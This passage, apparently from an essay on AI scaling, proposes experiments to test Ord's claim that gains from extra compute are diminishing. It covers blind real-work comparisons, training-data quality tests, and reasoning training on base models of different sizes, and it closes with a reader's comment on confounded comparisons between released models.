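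To test Ord's claim, researchers would need a series of models that differed only in compute. People would use the models for real work without knowing which one they had, while researchers recorded how much of the work each model completed to an acceptable standard. Test scores alone wouldn't be enough. Ord would be right if loss fell as predicted with each increase in compute while the gain in completed work kept shrinking, and wrong if the last increase brought as large a gain as earlier ones.

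A second experiment could test whether the added text caused the decline. Researchers would train two models of the same size on equal amounts of text, one with extra forum comments and the other with extra textbooks and code. If the model trained on more textbooks and code did much more useful work, a shortage of good text would be a plausible cause of the decline. If the two did equally well, the cause would more likely be that larger models have mostly rare and minor things left to learn.

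It would also help to compare a model of GPT-4.5's size with a smaller one after giving both the same reasoning training. Chen told Kantrowitz that models need knowledge to build reasoning on, which suggests that a larger base model should make a better reasoning model. If so, some of the value of GPT-4.5's pretraining never showed in the product OpenAI sold. In a February 2026 comment under Ord's essay, a user called Peter complained that comparisons between released models mix changes in the base model, the post-training and the test settings, and that separating these would take experiments with fixed budgets over several generations of models.
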